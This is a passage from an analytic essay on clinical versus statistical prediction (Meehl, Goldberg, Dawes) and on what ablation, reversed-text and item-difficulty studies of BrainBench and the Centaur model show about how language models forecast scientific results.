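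The data came from Meehl, who had collected test results from 861 psychiatric patients. Their hospitals had diagnosed each one as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, an older term for people who have conditions such as severe anxiety but stay in touch with reality. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. Meehl had picked this task because psychologists believed that the diagnosis depended on the whole pattern of scores, so a formula that only adds up the scores should miss it.

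For each psychologist, Goldberg found the formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the patients' real diagnoses at this stage, so the formula reproduced any mistakes the psychologist made about which scores mattered. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the real diagnoses, and the typical formula's results correlated 0.31. By a later count, 26 of the 29 psychologists were less accurate than the formulas based on their own ratings.

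Goldberg's explanation is that people "have their days". They get bored, tired or distracted, and rate the same set of scores differently on different days. The weighted sum keeps the psychologist's general policy but removes this inconsistency.

The effect can be worked out with the lens model equation, which psychologists developed in the 1960s to break an expert's accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

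Here rₐ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between their judgments and the outcomes. Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the outcomes. Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the expert's own judgments, which roughly measures consistency. G is the agreement between those two sums. C measures whatever the expert gets right that no weighted sum captures, such as an informative combination of scores.

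Suppose the best formula correlates 0.5 with the outcome. An expert applies exactly the same formula, so G is 1, but with a consistency of only 0.7, and knows nothing useful beyond it, so C is 0. Then

rₐ = 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0 = 0.35

The expert knows everything in the formula but still does much worse. To match the formula's 0.5, the expert would need additional insight corresponding to a C of about 0.24.

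The typical psychologist in Goldberg's study had a C of 0.08, a G of 0.68, an Rₑ of 0.46 and an Rₛ of 0.77. The weighted sum therefore accounts for about 0.24 of the psychologist's accuracy, and the additional insight for about 0.05. The copy loses that 0.05 but, being perfectly consistent, scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. These psychologists did know something that the formula lacked, but it added slightly less to their accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

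The equation slightly understates how consistent experts are, because it counts any departure from a weighted sum as inconsistency. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of Meehl's data, found that the psychologists also responded systematically to how widely a patient's scores were scattered. A weighted sum misses this, so some of their apparent inconsistency came from a consistent method.

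Averaging several experts' judgments also reduces inconsistency, because random errors tend to cancel while any insight the experts share remains. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the averages correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a weighted sum fitted to those averages. BrainBench scored neuroscientists one at a time, whereas a language model computes the same perplexity every time for the same abstract. Some of the gap between the neuroscientists and the model may therefore be noise that averaging a panel's answers would have reduced.

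### Crude weights and missing feedback

Consistency can't fully explain the formulas' advantage, because Goldberg's copies were mediocre. A formula fitted directly to the patients' diagnoses could reach 0.46. Even a crude formula that adds three MMPI scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how crude a formula could be. With Bernard Corrigan, he had taken data from several earlier studies and given each variable a random weight. They fixed only the direction, so that higher test scores, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They repeated this 10,000 times for each study. They also tried giving every variable the same weight, after putting all of them on a common scale. These are the correlations with the true outcomes:

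| What people predicted | Average judge | Formula copied from the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
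| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the formulas copied from people, or better, and equal weights did better still. The judge's figure in the last row is uncertain because Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with later results for only 23 of the 111 students. But the pattern holds without that row.

Crude weighting works because formulas that weight each variable in the same direction usually give similar answers. For example, if X and Y are unrelated variables on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.8, even though each gives double weight to a different variable. Careful weighting therefore improves predictions little, and in small samples it can make them worse because the weights fit chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases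 per variable before they predict better than equal ones. The study of psychiatric patients had far more than that, and it is the only row where fitted weights clearly did better.

People are poor at combining different kinds of quantities in their heads. Dawes gives the example of comparing an applicant who has an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Most admissions officers would agree that a high exam score can make up for lower grades, but few know how widely each number varies or how well it predicts success.

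Experts also have less opportunity to learn from outcomes. A formula's weights can be fitted to hundreds of recorded outcomes, but clinicians often never find out what happened to a patient, and what they do find out can mislead them. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that some diners are bad tippers, serves them less attentively and gets the small tip he expected. An admissions officer can be misled in a similar way when a favoured student does well, perhaps because the programme was good.

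But better feedback alone may not make people as accurate as a formula. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes an attempt to train people on Goldberg's task. The crude formula, which used five MMPI scores, was right about 70% of the time. Trainees made about 4,000 practice judgments by going repeatedly through 300 new cases, each with the correct diagnosis printed on the back. None reached the formula's accuracy. Some were then allowed to see the formula's answer before giving their own. They improved, but every one would have done better by always copying it.

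### Scoring by averages

Recht argues that the way researchers set up these contests nearly settles the result in advance. Meehl compared clinicians and formulas on questions with a short list of possible answers, using information that could be written down in a standard form, and judged each by its average score. Suppose that everyone with the same recorded facts x must get the same forecast p(x), that nₓ of the N people have those facts, and that a share qₓ of them turn out to be a "yes". With S as the score for a single forecast, the average is

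S_avg = Σₓ (nₓ/N) · [ qₓ · S(p(x), 1) + (1 − qₓ) · S(p(x), 0) ]

The best forecast for each group depends only on the scoring rule and qₓ, the rate of "yes" outcomes in that group. So a forecaster who uses only the recorded facts can do no better than someone who knows the rates and applies them mechanically.

If 70% of prisoners with a certain record stay out of trouble after release, a table that forecasts success for all of them is right 70% of the time. A psychiatrist might instead try to pick out the 30% who will get into trouble, and forecast success for only 70% of the prisoners. These forecasts look more discriminating than the table's, but if the psychiatrist has no information that separates the two groups, they will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

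Recht calls this a rigged game, which goes a bit too far. The algebra describes the best table in hindsight, but a real formula has to estimate the rates from past cases, often with too little data. Real formulas could have fallen well short of the ideal, and clinicians' additional information could have more than made up for their inconsistency, but the studies show that this seldom happens. Recht is right, though, that the conditions of the contest favor the formula. BrainBench closely matches those conditions, with two possible answers, text that a computer can read and an average score.

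### Broken legs

Experts can beat the best formula only by using something it leaves out. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A table based on past Fridays gives a 90% chance that he will go tonight. But anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will put the chance near zero, and will almost certainly be right.

No table of the professor's past Fridays could supply that answer, because he hadn't broken his leg before. Someone could add a column for broken legs, but they would first have to think of it, and then of food poisoning, blizzards and cinema fires. A person who knows what a trip to the cinema requires can deal with all of these without listing them in advance. In the terms used earlier, they have a causal model, so they can recognise that a fact matters even if they have never seen it alongside the outcome.

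This seems to give experts a large advantage, yet it rarely shows up in the studies. Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggest that clinicians see too many exceptions. If a formula for a yes-or-no question is right 90% of the time, an expert who overrules it at random will be right in only 10% of the overruled cases. Overruling improves accuracy only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in the cases the expert chooses. A broken leg is easily enough reason to expect that, but a feeling that a patient is somehow different usually isn't.

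Meehl proposed testing clinicians who trusted such feelings by counting how often they were right on the cases they called special. This is a fair test of whether to follow the clinician, but it can undervalue knowledge of rare events. If broken legs turn up on one Friday in a thousand, knowing about them raises a forecaster's average accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who understands why people go to the cinema would therefore score almost the same as someone who has only the table.

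The opposite error is to reject a formula because its mistakes look silly. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using the MMPI formula because it made obvious errors, even though neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any psychologist who did better. The professor's table is obviously wrong when he breaks his leg, but it may still be the best guide for other Fridays.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical case from the 1990s in which information missing from the data could have led to patients' deaths. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate program was a neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time,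 compared with 77% for a simpler statistical formula.

Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, and one of its rules assigned patients with asthma a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

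The program had therefore correctly learned that, in these hospitals, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, and a test on new patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But the project was meant to guide decisions about admission, and the forecast was accurate only for patients who received the usual care. A doctor who sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk would have endangered them by taking away the care that made the risk low.

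The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they couldn't read its rules, and it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. In 2015, Caruana's team fitted a newer type of model, whose parts doctors can inspect one by one, and found the same apparent benefit from asthma. A history of chest pain or heart disease also seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons.

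Doctors recognised that the asthma rule was misleading because they knew that hospitals give such patients intensive care. That knowledge would not have improved their predictions of deaths among patients treated in the usual way. It might even have made the predictions worse, if a doctor had considered how dangerous asthma is but forgotten how well intensive care works.

### How far the comparison applies to language models

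A sum with random weights can beat trained judges, so beating experts is not by itself evidence of understanding. Dawes's favourite formula, for example, predicts how happy a couple are from how often they make love minus how often they argue. In one study, all 12 unhappily married couples argued more often than they made love, but only 2 of the 30 happy couples did. Someone could use this formula without understanding marriage, or even knowing whether arguing causes unhappiness or results from it.

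An expert who loses to a formula may still understand the field. The imaginary expert in the lens model example knows the right formula perfectly but loses by applying it inconsistently. In a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes describes, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recording a number of features and then rating the overall severity. Their overall ratings were useless for predicting how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival, so the doctors had identified features that mattered but failed to combine them well.

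This defence of experts has a limit. In 1970 the psychologist Robert Holt suggested that clinicians' real job might be to understand patients rather than predict what they will do. Dawes replied that understanding and prediction are different, but that few people would accept an understanding that brought *no* ability to predict. That seems right. If neuroscientists had done no better than chance on BrainBench, it would have been fair to wonder what they knew, but they did clearly better.

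A formula's knowledge comes from people, which weakens the comparison with experts. Dawes held that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. Someone had to decide that a prisoner's work record was worth a point, that exam scores count in a student's favour, and that a diseased cell looks a certain way. People do most of the intellectual work before the formula is used, and the formula only adds up the numbers, so it is easy to deny that it understands anything.

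The models in BrainBench had to learn from text which words matter in which experiment, such as "hippocampus" in one and "dopamine" in another, because nobody gave them a list of variables. The task also changes from item to item. Burgess could count what had happened to hundreds of men with similar records, but there is no table of past outcomes for an experiment that nobody has done before. To use past studies, a model must somehow pick out the ones that are relevantly similar. That is close to the skill Dawes reserved for experts, so one can't dismiss a language model's success as mere adding, as one can with Burgess's points.

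Still, scientists did some of this work for the models too. They chose what to measure and which few facts they thought a reader of each abstract needed. The training text also contains scientists' opinions about what tends to cause what, so a language model may partly resemble Goldberg's copies, which applied the experts' policy more consistently than the experts did. But the models can't only be copying opinions, because they also learned from the results that papers report.

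A model that finds its own variables may also find the wrong ones. The pneumonia programs worked from a fixed list of medical facts, and they still learned a pattern produced by hospital routine. A model that can draw on any regularity in millions of papers has many more chances to learn such patterns. Researchers need ablations to find out what a language model's forecast depends on, whereas anyone could see what Burgess's formula depended on by reading its 21 facts.

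## Do the models use the details of a study?

On BrainBench, the altered words alone might be enough for a model to choose well. If neuroscientists report increases more often than decreases, a model could beat chance by always choosing "increases". Luo and colleagues checked for this by removing the rest of the abstract, and then by mixing up results from different studies.

### Results without their study

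For the first check, Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences with altered results, one at a time, and compared each model's perplexity for the original and altered versions. When an abstract had several such sentences, they averaged the scores. Accuracy was far lower than with full abstracts. They plotted the accuracies without printing the values, so readers have to estimate the size of the drop from the plot.

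Accuracy would have fallen somewhat even if the models had always ignored the background and method, because this check scored each altered sentence separately, while the choice between full abstracts depends on all the altered sentences together. For example, if a model judges about 65% of single sentences correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three altered sentences would be correct about 72% of the time, without using the rest of the abstract.

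Luo and colleagues also tracked, for one model, whether the true or the altered version of each abstract had the lower perplexity as more of the text was included. The true version had the lower perplexity for 74% of abstracts when the text ran to the end of the first altered sentence, and for 83% when it included the whole abstract. The later sentences therefore raised this model's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

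They also recorded the preference at the first altered word:

| | True version favoured at the end | False version favoured at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True version favoured at the first altered word | 63% | 8% |
| False version favoured at the first altered word | 20% | 9% |

The model was already right 71% of the time at the first altered word. The two versions are identical up to that word, so the model could use only the background, the method, any unaltered results and its general word preferences. This is the closest BrainBench comes to a real forecast. The experts were right less often, 63.4% of the time, even though they could read both versions to the end.

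The models might also need only some neuroscience around a result, whether or not it comes from the right study. A few sentences about neurons might simply prepare a model for technical vocabulary. For the second check, the researchers therefore swapped result sentences between abstracts from the same subfield, in both the original and the altered versions, and kept the number of results in each abstract the same. A result about sleep and memory might follow a description of an experiment on attention.

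The models were less accurate with these mixed abstracts than with the real ones, but more accurate than with single sentences. A general neuroscience setting therefore helps, and the matching study helps more. A mismatched background probably does some harm by pointing the model towards the wrong result, but not enough to cancel the benefit of the general setting.

Together, the two checks make it very unlikely that the models rely only on the wording of the results. The models connect a result with the study it came from, but the checks can't identify which part of the study matters.

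### Learning from neuroscience papers alone

The small GPT-2 models that Luo and colleagues trained only on neuroscience also did worse when they were given single sentences, so they too had learned to use the rest of the abstract. This suggests that connecting a result with its study may not require the reasoning a scientist would use, which involves reading the method, thinking about what it does to the brain and working out what should follow.

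Those models were trained on only 1.3 billion tokens of text, compared with about two trillion for Llama 2, one of the larger models in the original test. The text came from about 333,000 abstracts and 123,000 full articles in 100 journals, without the figures and tables. The models had to learn English grammar as well as neuroscience from it.

Training on general text first made little difference for a model of this size. A GPT-2 trained on ordinary web pages and then on the neuroscience papers scored 63.5%, almost the same as the version trained only on neuroscience. The neuroscience-only version depended on its rebuilt tokenizer, because a technical term kept whole takes up less of the limited text a model can process at once. GPT-4 classified about 25% of the new tokenizer's vocabulary as related to neuroscience, compared with 12% for the standard tokenizer.

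Specialised training could also make up for size. The largest model trained only on neuroscience scored 72% on BrainBench, slightly above the 70.5% of TinyLlama, a larger general-purpose model with 1.1 billion weights.

Luo and colleagues take this to suggest that many discoveries may largely be "iterations of noisy signals from decades of scientific literature". The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because choosing the true result from two finished abstracts is much easier than thinking of the experiment, and someone had already thought of the experiment for every item.

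### Reading backwards

Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on reversed text, in which "sleep improves memory" becomes "yromem sevorpmi peels". These models scored slightly higher than the ones trained on normal text, though the difference could easily be chance. The largest reversed-text model scored higher than the experts.

It is tempting to conclude that the models don't care what the text says. But reversal removes nothing from it. Anyone could recover the original by reading from the other end, and every statistical connection between a method and a result survives. In symbols, both directions give the whole text the same probability:

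p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

Suppose a literature contains 100 papers. In 50 of them, researchers silence a brain region, and memory gets worse in 40. In the other 50, they stimulate it, and memory gets worse in 10. A model that reads forwards predicts the result from the method. It gives "silence" a probability of 0.5 and then "worse" a probability of 0.8, so the pair has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A model that reads backwards predicts the method from the result. It gives "worse" a probability of 0.5, because half the papers report worse memory, and then "silence" a probability of 0.8, because 40 of those 50 papers involved silencing. The pair again has a probability of 0.4.

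An ideal learner would therefore do equally well in both directions. Real networks might not, because one direction could be harder to learn, so the experiment was worth doing. It shows that the models don't need to read text in the order people do. It doesn't show whether they rely on scientific content, because the reversed text still contains all of it. It also doesn't count against a causal model, because causal knowledge can be used to reason from effects back to causes, as when a doctor who knows which diseases cause which symptoms works out the disease from the symptoms.

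The reversed models did have higher perplexity, meaning they gave each token a lower probability on average, both on neuroscience papers in general and on the true BrainBench abstracts. Some of this difference may come from the tokenizers, since the reversed models split the text into different tokens. In any case, a model can be worse at predicting neuroscience text overall and still be just as good at telling a true result from a false one.

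### Which items are hard

The models and the neuroscientists mostly struggled with different items, whereas one would expect them to struggle with the same ones if the models used a study's details in the way neuroscientists do. The correlation in item difficulty between models and experts averaged 0.15, and none of the fifteen models exceeded 0.19. Between pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.75, and no pair was below 0.59. With the 100 items that GPT-4 wrote, Luo and colleagues found somewhat more agreement between models and experts, at 0.27, but also more among the models, at 0.83.

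The small GPT-2 models show the same pattern. Those trained on normal text had a correlation of 0.13 with the experts, and those trained on reversed text had a correlation of 0.05. Reading direction may therefore slightly affect which items are hard for a model, even though it doesn't affect the score.

Both of the main figures need some correction. With only about five answers per item, chance would add about 20 percentage points of scatter to the experts' measured accuracies. If their true accuracy varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 15 points, even someone who knew the true difficulty of every item would reach a correlation of only about 0.6. On that assumption, the observed correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.25, which is weak but no longer close to zero.

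The agreement of 0.75 among models is probably inflated, because some of it may reflect how heavily the editors altered each abstract. Luo and colleagues measured an abstract's difficulty for a model by the gap between the perplexities of the original and altered versions, and perplexity is an average over the whole text. One abstract in their examples has eight altered words, and another might have only one in 300. The gap will tend to be larger for the first in any language model, regardless of how much neuroscience the model has learned.

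Still, noise can't be the whole reason experts and models disagree. Luo and colleagues report that combining human and machine judgments on BrainBench gives better results than either alone. If the experts' judgments were only a noisier version of the models' judgments, adding them shouldn't help much. The experts seem to use information that the models don't, although nobody has established what it is.

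### Does it help to reason step by step?

Luo and colleagues suspect that forecasting in neuroscience combines many weak signals. To test this, they proposed having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. They expect this to help only if the right answer follows by deduction.

Developers have since trained many models to reason in this way, but the proposed test is still missing. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, lists BrainBench among the tests for neuroscience. It also reports that no work directly evaluates the step-by-step reasoning of neuroscience models; developers check the final answers instead.

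The nearest evidence comes from forecasts about AI research, where a model has to pick the more successful of two ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports that Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored about five percentage points higher when it reasoned first. OpenAI's GPT-5 improved steadily with more time to think, though the gains shrank. Llama 3.1, which lacks special training in reasoning, got worse when simply told to reason, falling from 30.02% to 27.38%. Both figures are well below the 50% expected from guessing between two ideas, so the scoring must reflect something besides which idea a model prefers, perhaps a failure to answer consistently.

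The team also trained small Qwen3 models on the outcomes of past comparisons. On a separate set of test questions, the model that answered directly scored 63.43%, while models trained to reason first scored between 56.46% and 67.49%, depending on the training method. Most of the skill came from learning how earlier ideas had turned out, since the best training in reasoning added about four points and some methods made the forecasts worse.

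These results are weak evidence against the conjecture that reasoning won't help, at least for AI research, but they don't refute the idea behind it. A model can use its written steps to recall relevant studies and weigh them against each other. This combines faint signals and involves little deduction. A model might also fail to benefit because it reasons badly, even in a field where good reasoning would give the answer.

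The original BrainBench scores came from perplexities, which are computed without the model writing anything. A reasoning model tested on the benchmark would have to state its choice in words, and Luo and colleagues warn that stated answers can be less reliable than a model's probabilities. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to compare stated answers from the same model with and without the written steps.

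### Centaur and its instructions

Removing the context greatly reduced the models' performance on BrainBench. When researchers tried something similar with a model called Centaur, its performance fell surprisingly little, and the argument that followed is a good guide to how much one can conclude from either result.

A team led by Marcel Binz presented Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts covering more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each transcript records one participant's session, including the instructions, what the person saw, which button they pressed and what happened next. Centaur predicts the next press better than many of the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments.

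Centaur predicts a person's next choice, whereas the task in BrainBench is to predict a study's finding. Centaur can also draw on the person's earlier choices, which BrainBench doesn't provide. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and someone who has pressed the same button nine times will quite likely press it again. A model could predict a good deal from such habits without using any information about the experiment.

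Xie and Zhu (2025) argued that this was happening in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. For four experiments, they cut the transcripts down to little more than the participants' earlier choices, and much of the accuracy remained.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with a false one to always answer J, whatever else the text contained. When they removed everything except the participant's earlier choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks. They concluded that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

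The result with nothing but earlier choices is striking and supports them on those two tasks, but the other two tests are weaker. In one of the four tasks, participants decide whether to plant trees in a garden. Even without the instructions, the transcript shows roughly that the person sees a tree with leafiness 4, presses J, gets no points and learns that accepting the tree would have earned 50. Most readers could work out the rules after a few rounds. Deleting the instructions therefore removes little information, and we should expect even a model that understands the task perfectly well to lose only a little accuracy.

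The false instruction has a different problem. Centaur is meant to predict what people did. If a transcript begins with an instruction to press J every time and then records someone pressing other buttons, a psychologist reading it would sensibly predict that the person will keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur makes the same prediction when it doesn't answer J, but Liu and Ding treat this as a failure to understand.

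Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better on all four tasks with the original transcript than with any of the changed ones. This means Centaur was using something in the missing text, and the dispute is about how much of that text it used.

### Masking what participants saw

The most thorough answer to these critics came from outside the Centaur team. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and tested eight of them, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, on 27 experiments. They removed the parts of the transcript in stages, and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

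R = (ln k − NLL_ablated) / (ln k − NLL_full)

k is the number of buttons, and NLL is the average surprisal of the participant's choices under the model, calculated as for tokens but with natural logarithms. Giving every button the same probability results in an NLL of ln k, so R is 1 if the model predicts just as well with part of the transcript missing and 0 if it then does no better than guessing. With two buttons, ln k is about 0.69, so a model whose NLL rises from 0.50 with the full transcript to 0.53 with part of it missing keeps about 84% of its advantage over guessing.

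| What the model still saw | R, averaged over experiments |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The usual layout and the earlier choices, with vague placeholders for what the person saw and won | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices | −0.26 |

In the last two conditions, the model also got a bare statement of which buttons were available. The placeholders were phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", which removed the text's content while keeping its form.

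Oh and Gobet confirm Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little. They also confirm that participants' earlier choices are enough for prediction in two of the experiments Xie and Zhu used, but those two were unusual. Across all 27 experiments, the models lost all their predictive power without information about what the participants had seen and won.

Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar text, though. A perfect predictor that knew only the earlier choices would never score below zero, because it could always assign equal probabilities to the buttons. These models scored below zero because they gave high probabilities to the wrong buttons. A likely reason is that they had never been trained on transcripts full of placeholders. To find out how much can be predicted from the earlier choices alone, Oh and Gobet would have to train new models on the masked transcripts.

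Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier rounds of two experiments, which leaves the text looking normal. In one, people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The experimenters had drawn each set of three independently, so the order of the rounds was irrelevant, and shuffling them barely changed the models' predictions. In the other, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions, as it should. One experiment of each kind is weak evidence, but a model that merely continued a run of button presses would be unlikely to produce these results.

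Even so, Oh and Gobet don't think their models explain behaviour. They regard the models as a measure of how much of people's behaviour is predictable, which psychologists can use to see how far their own theories fall short.

The Centaur dispute makes the BrainBench ablations easier to interpret. When a model does nearly as well without some piece of text, either it never used that text or it got the same information elsewhere, and the score doesn't show which. A large drop in score is more informative, as long as what remains still resembles text the model was trained on. Single sentences from neuroscience abstracts resemble such text much more than transcripts full of placeholders do.

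### Why removing text can't reveal a causal model

A language model's accuracy should fall when the method is missing or wrong, whether the model relies on patterns in the literature or on a causal model. For the mice whose hippocampus researchers silence during sleep, one program might predict the result from a tally of published studies, and another from a representation of how memory depends on the hippocampus. Without the sentence about silencing, both would have to guess. Either program could also have learned from reversed text, so the BrainBench results are equally likely whichever one the language models resemble.

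Changing the training text could in principle reveal more, because researchers can choose what to leave out. Luo and colleagues suggest adding psychology papers, or giving more weight to highly cited papers, to see what helps prediction in neuroscience. A more direct test would be to remove every study that silenced the hippocampus, which would leave the first program with no results to tally, and then test the model on those studies.

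But it could still predict from a tally of results in similar studies, such as those on neighbouring brain regions or on drugs that quiet the hippocampus, and it might do quite well without representing why any of them came out as they did. The researchers could remove those papers too, but at some point they would also be removing the evidence from which a model could learn what the hippocampus does. If the model then failed, they would learn nothing about how it uses such evidence when it has it.

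## How much accuracy could come from how science is published and written?

The background and method in an abstract describe an experiment, but they also reflect how people chose it, wrote it up and got it published. The models tested on BrainBench clearly use these passages, since their accuracy dropped sharply when Luo and colleagues showed them only the altered result sentences. A model could use the background and method to infer what the researchers hoped to find, or had already found, without learning much about the brain.

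At least four cues could raise a score in this way.

| Cue | Shortcut it allows | Where the shortcut fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journals publish positive results more often | Bet that the study found the effect it was looking for | Null results, meaning studies that found no effect |
| Authors write the introduction after they know the result | Pick the result that the introduction prepares the reader for | Descriptions written before the experiment |
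| A paper that proposes a method usually reports that it beats the older methods it is compared with, called baselines | Pick whichever method looks new | Comparisons between two baselines |
| An editor's replacement words may fit the text less well than the author's own | Pick the version that reads more smoothly | Tests where an editor has reworded both versions |

Clumsy editing can help identify the right answer only in a test like BrainBench, where someone has altered one of the options. The other cues could also improve forecasts of real experiments, as long as scientists keep publishing in the usual way.

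### How positive the literature is

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, for which researchers submit the introduction and method before they collect any data. The journal decides at that point whether to publish, whatever the results turn out to be. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports.

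Someone who always predicted that the hypothesis would be supported would therefore be right almost every time on the ordinary papers, and slightly less than half the time on the registered reports. The gap may overstate publication bias, because researchers might choose the registered format for hypotheses they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues think the format plausibly contributes to the gap by reducing publication bias, the number of false positives researchers produce, or both.

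Repeating published studies gives a similar picture. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) calls this sort of difference the null result gap. For a hypothesis h in the published literature,

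Δ = P(the literature presents h as successful) − P(h is true or replicates)

With the psychology figures, Δ is about 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61. This is rough, since a repeat can miss a real effect.

The gap matters because BrainBench marks answers against what the paper reported, without repeating the experiment to check it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 abstracts report effects that don't exist, and that the altered versions report the opposite effects. Someone who knew everything about the brain but nothing about neuroscientists would get the other 60 right. Neither version of the 40 false findings is true, so this person would have to guess and would get about 20 of them right, scoring about 80% overall. A model that had learned which false effects neuroscientists tend to report could score higher.

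The 40 is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for BrainBench. But if any of its abstracts are wrong about the brain, knowledge of the brain alone can't reliably produce a perfect score.

### A rule that knows no neuroscience

A hypothetical test uses 100 abstracts whose introductions each lead the reader to expect a particular result. The study reports that result in 85 of them and the opposite in the other 15. An editor makes an altered version of each abstract by reversing the finding. A rule that always picks the version that agrees with the introduction would score 85% at identifying the originals. That is higher than the models' average on BrainBench, and applying the rule requires only enough vocabulary to follow the abstract.

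Real introductions don't always hint at the result. If a share s of them do, the hints are right 85% of the time, and the rule guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = 0.85 · s + 0.5 · (1 − s)

About 90% of abstracts would have to contain a hint to match the models' 81.4% accuracy, but only 38% to match the experts' 63.4%.

Hints could also be more reliable than this, because some phrases signal a surprising result. An abstract that opens with "It is widely assumed that sleep protects new memories" probably goes on to report that it doesn't, or at least not always. A model trained on many abstracts could learn what usually follows such an opening, and so get some of the 15 surprising results right as well.

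But the experts read the same introductions and scored far lower, so this cue can explain the models' lead only if experts miss or underuse it.

The experts might well underuse what they know about how science is published and written. They may have treated BrainBench as a test of neuroscience and tried to work out what the brain would do, instead of what the authors were leading up to. They may also have applied a good rule inconsistently, as the psychologists in Goldberg's study did. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

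Models and experts agree only weakly about which items are hard. If they relied on the same hints, surprising results should have misled both. This suggests that any hints the models use are mostly different from the experts', but the weak agreement could equally well mean that the models simply know more of the literature.

Checking whether models fail on surprising results would not be enough. Results usually surprise people because they go against earlier findings, so a model that relied on patterns in the literature would also fail on them. Removing the hints from the introductions would be a better test. Tu and colleagues go further and replace the abstract with a task description.

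There is somewhat more evidence on whether the models detected altered abstracts by their clumsy editing, and most of it suggests they didn't. If the altered sentences read badly, the models should have been able to spot them without the rest of the abstract, and they mostly couldn't. Language models also tend to assign high probability to each other's wording, so changes written by GPT-4 should have been harder for them to reject than changes written by neuroscientists, but the models scored about the same on both.

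Still, some awkwardness shows up only in context. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of mistakes it had made in earlier attempts, such as contradicting the abstract's conclusion or forgetting one of several necessary changes. People and GPT-4 checked the final items for quality, but smaller mismatches in tone could have remained. Researchers could measure their effect by having editors reword the true result as heavily as the false one.

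### Which of two AI research ideas works better?

The cue about new methods and baselines matters most in AI research, where a typical paper proposes a method and reports that it does better than earlier ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. They asked which method in each pair had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks, and left all results out of the descriptions.

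Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff in June 2024. The system could also search for older papers. Its accuracy was 77%, compared with about 51% for GPT-4.1 before the training.

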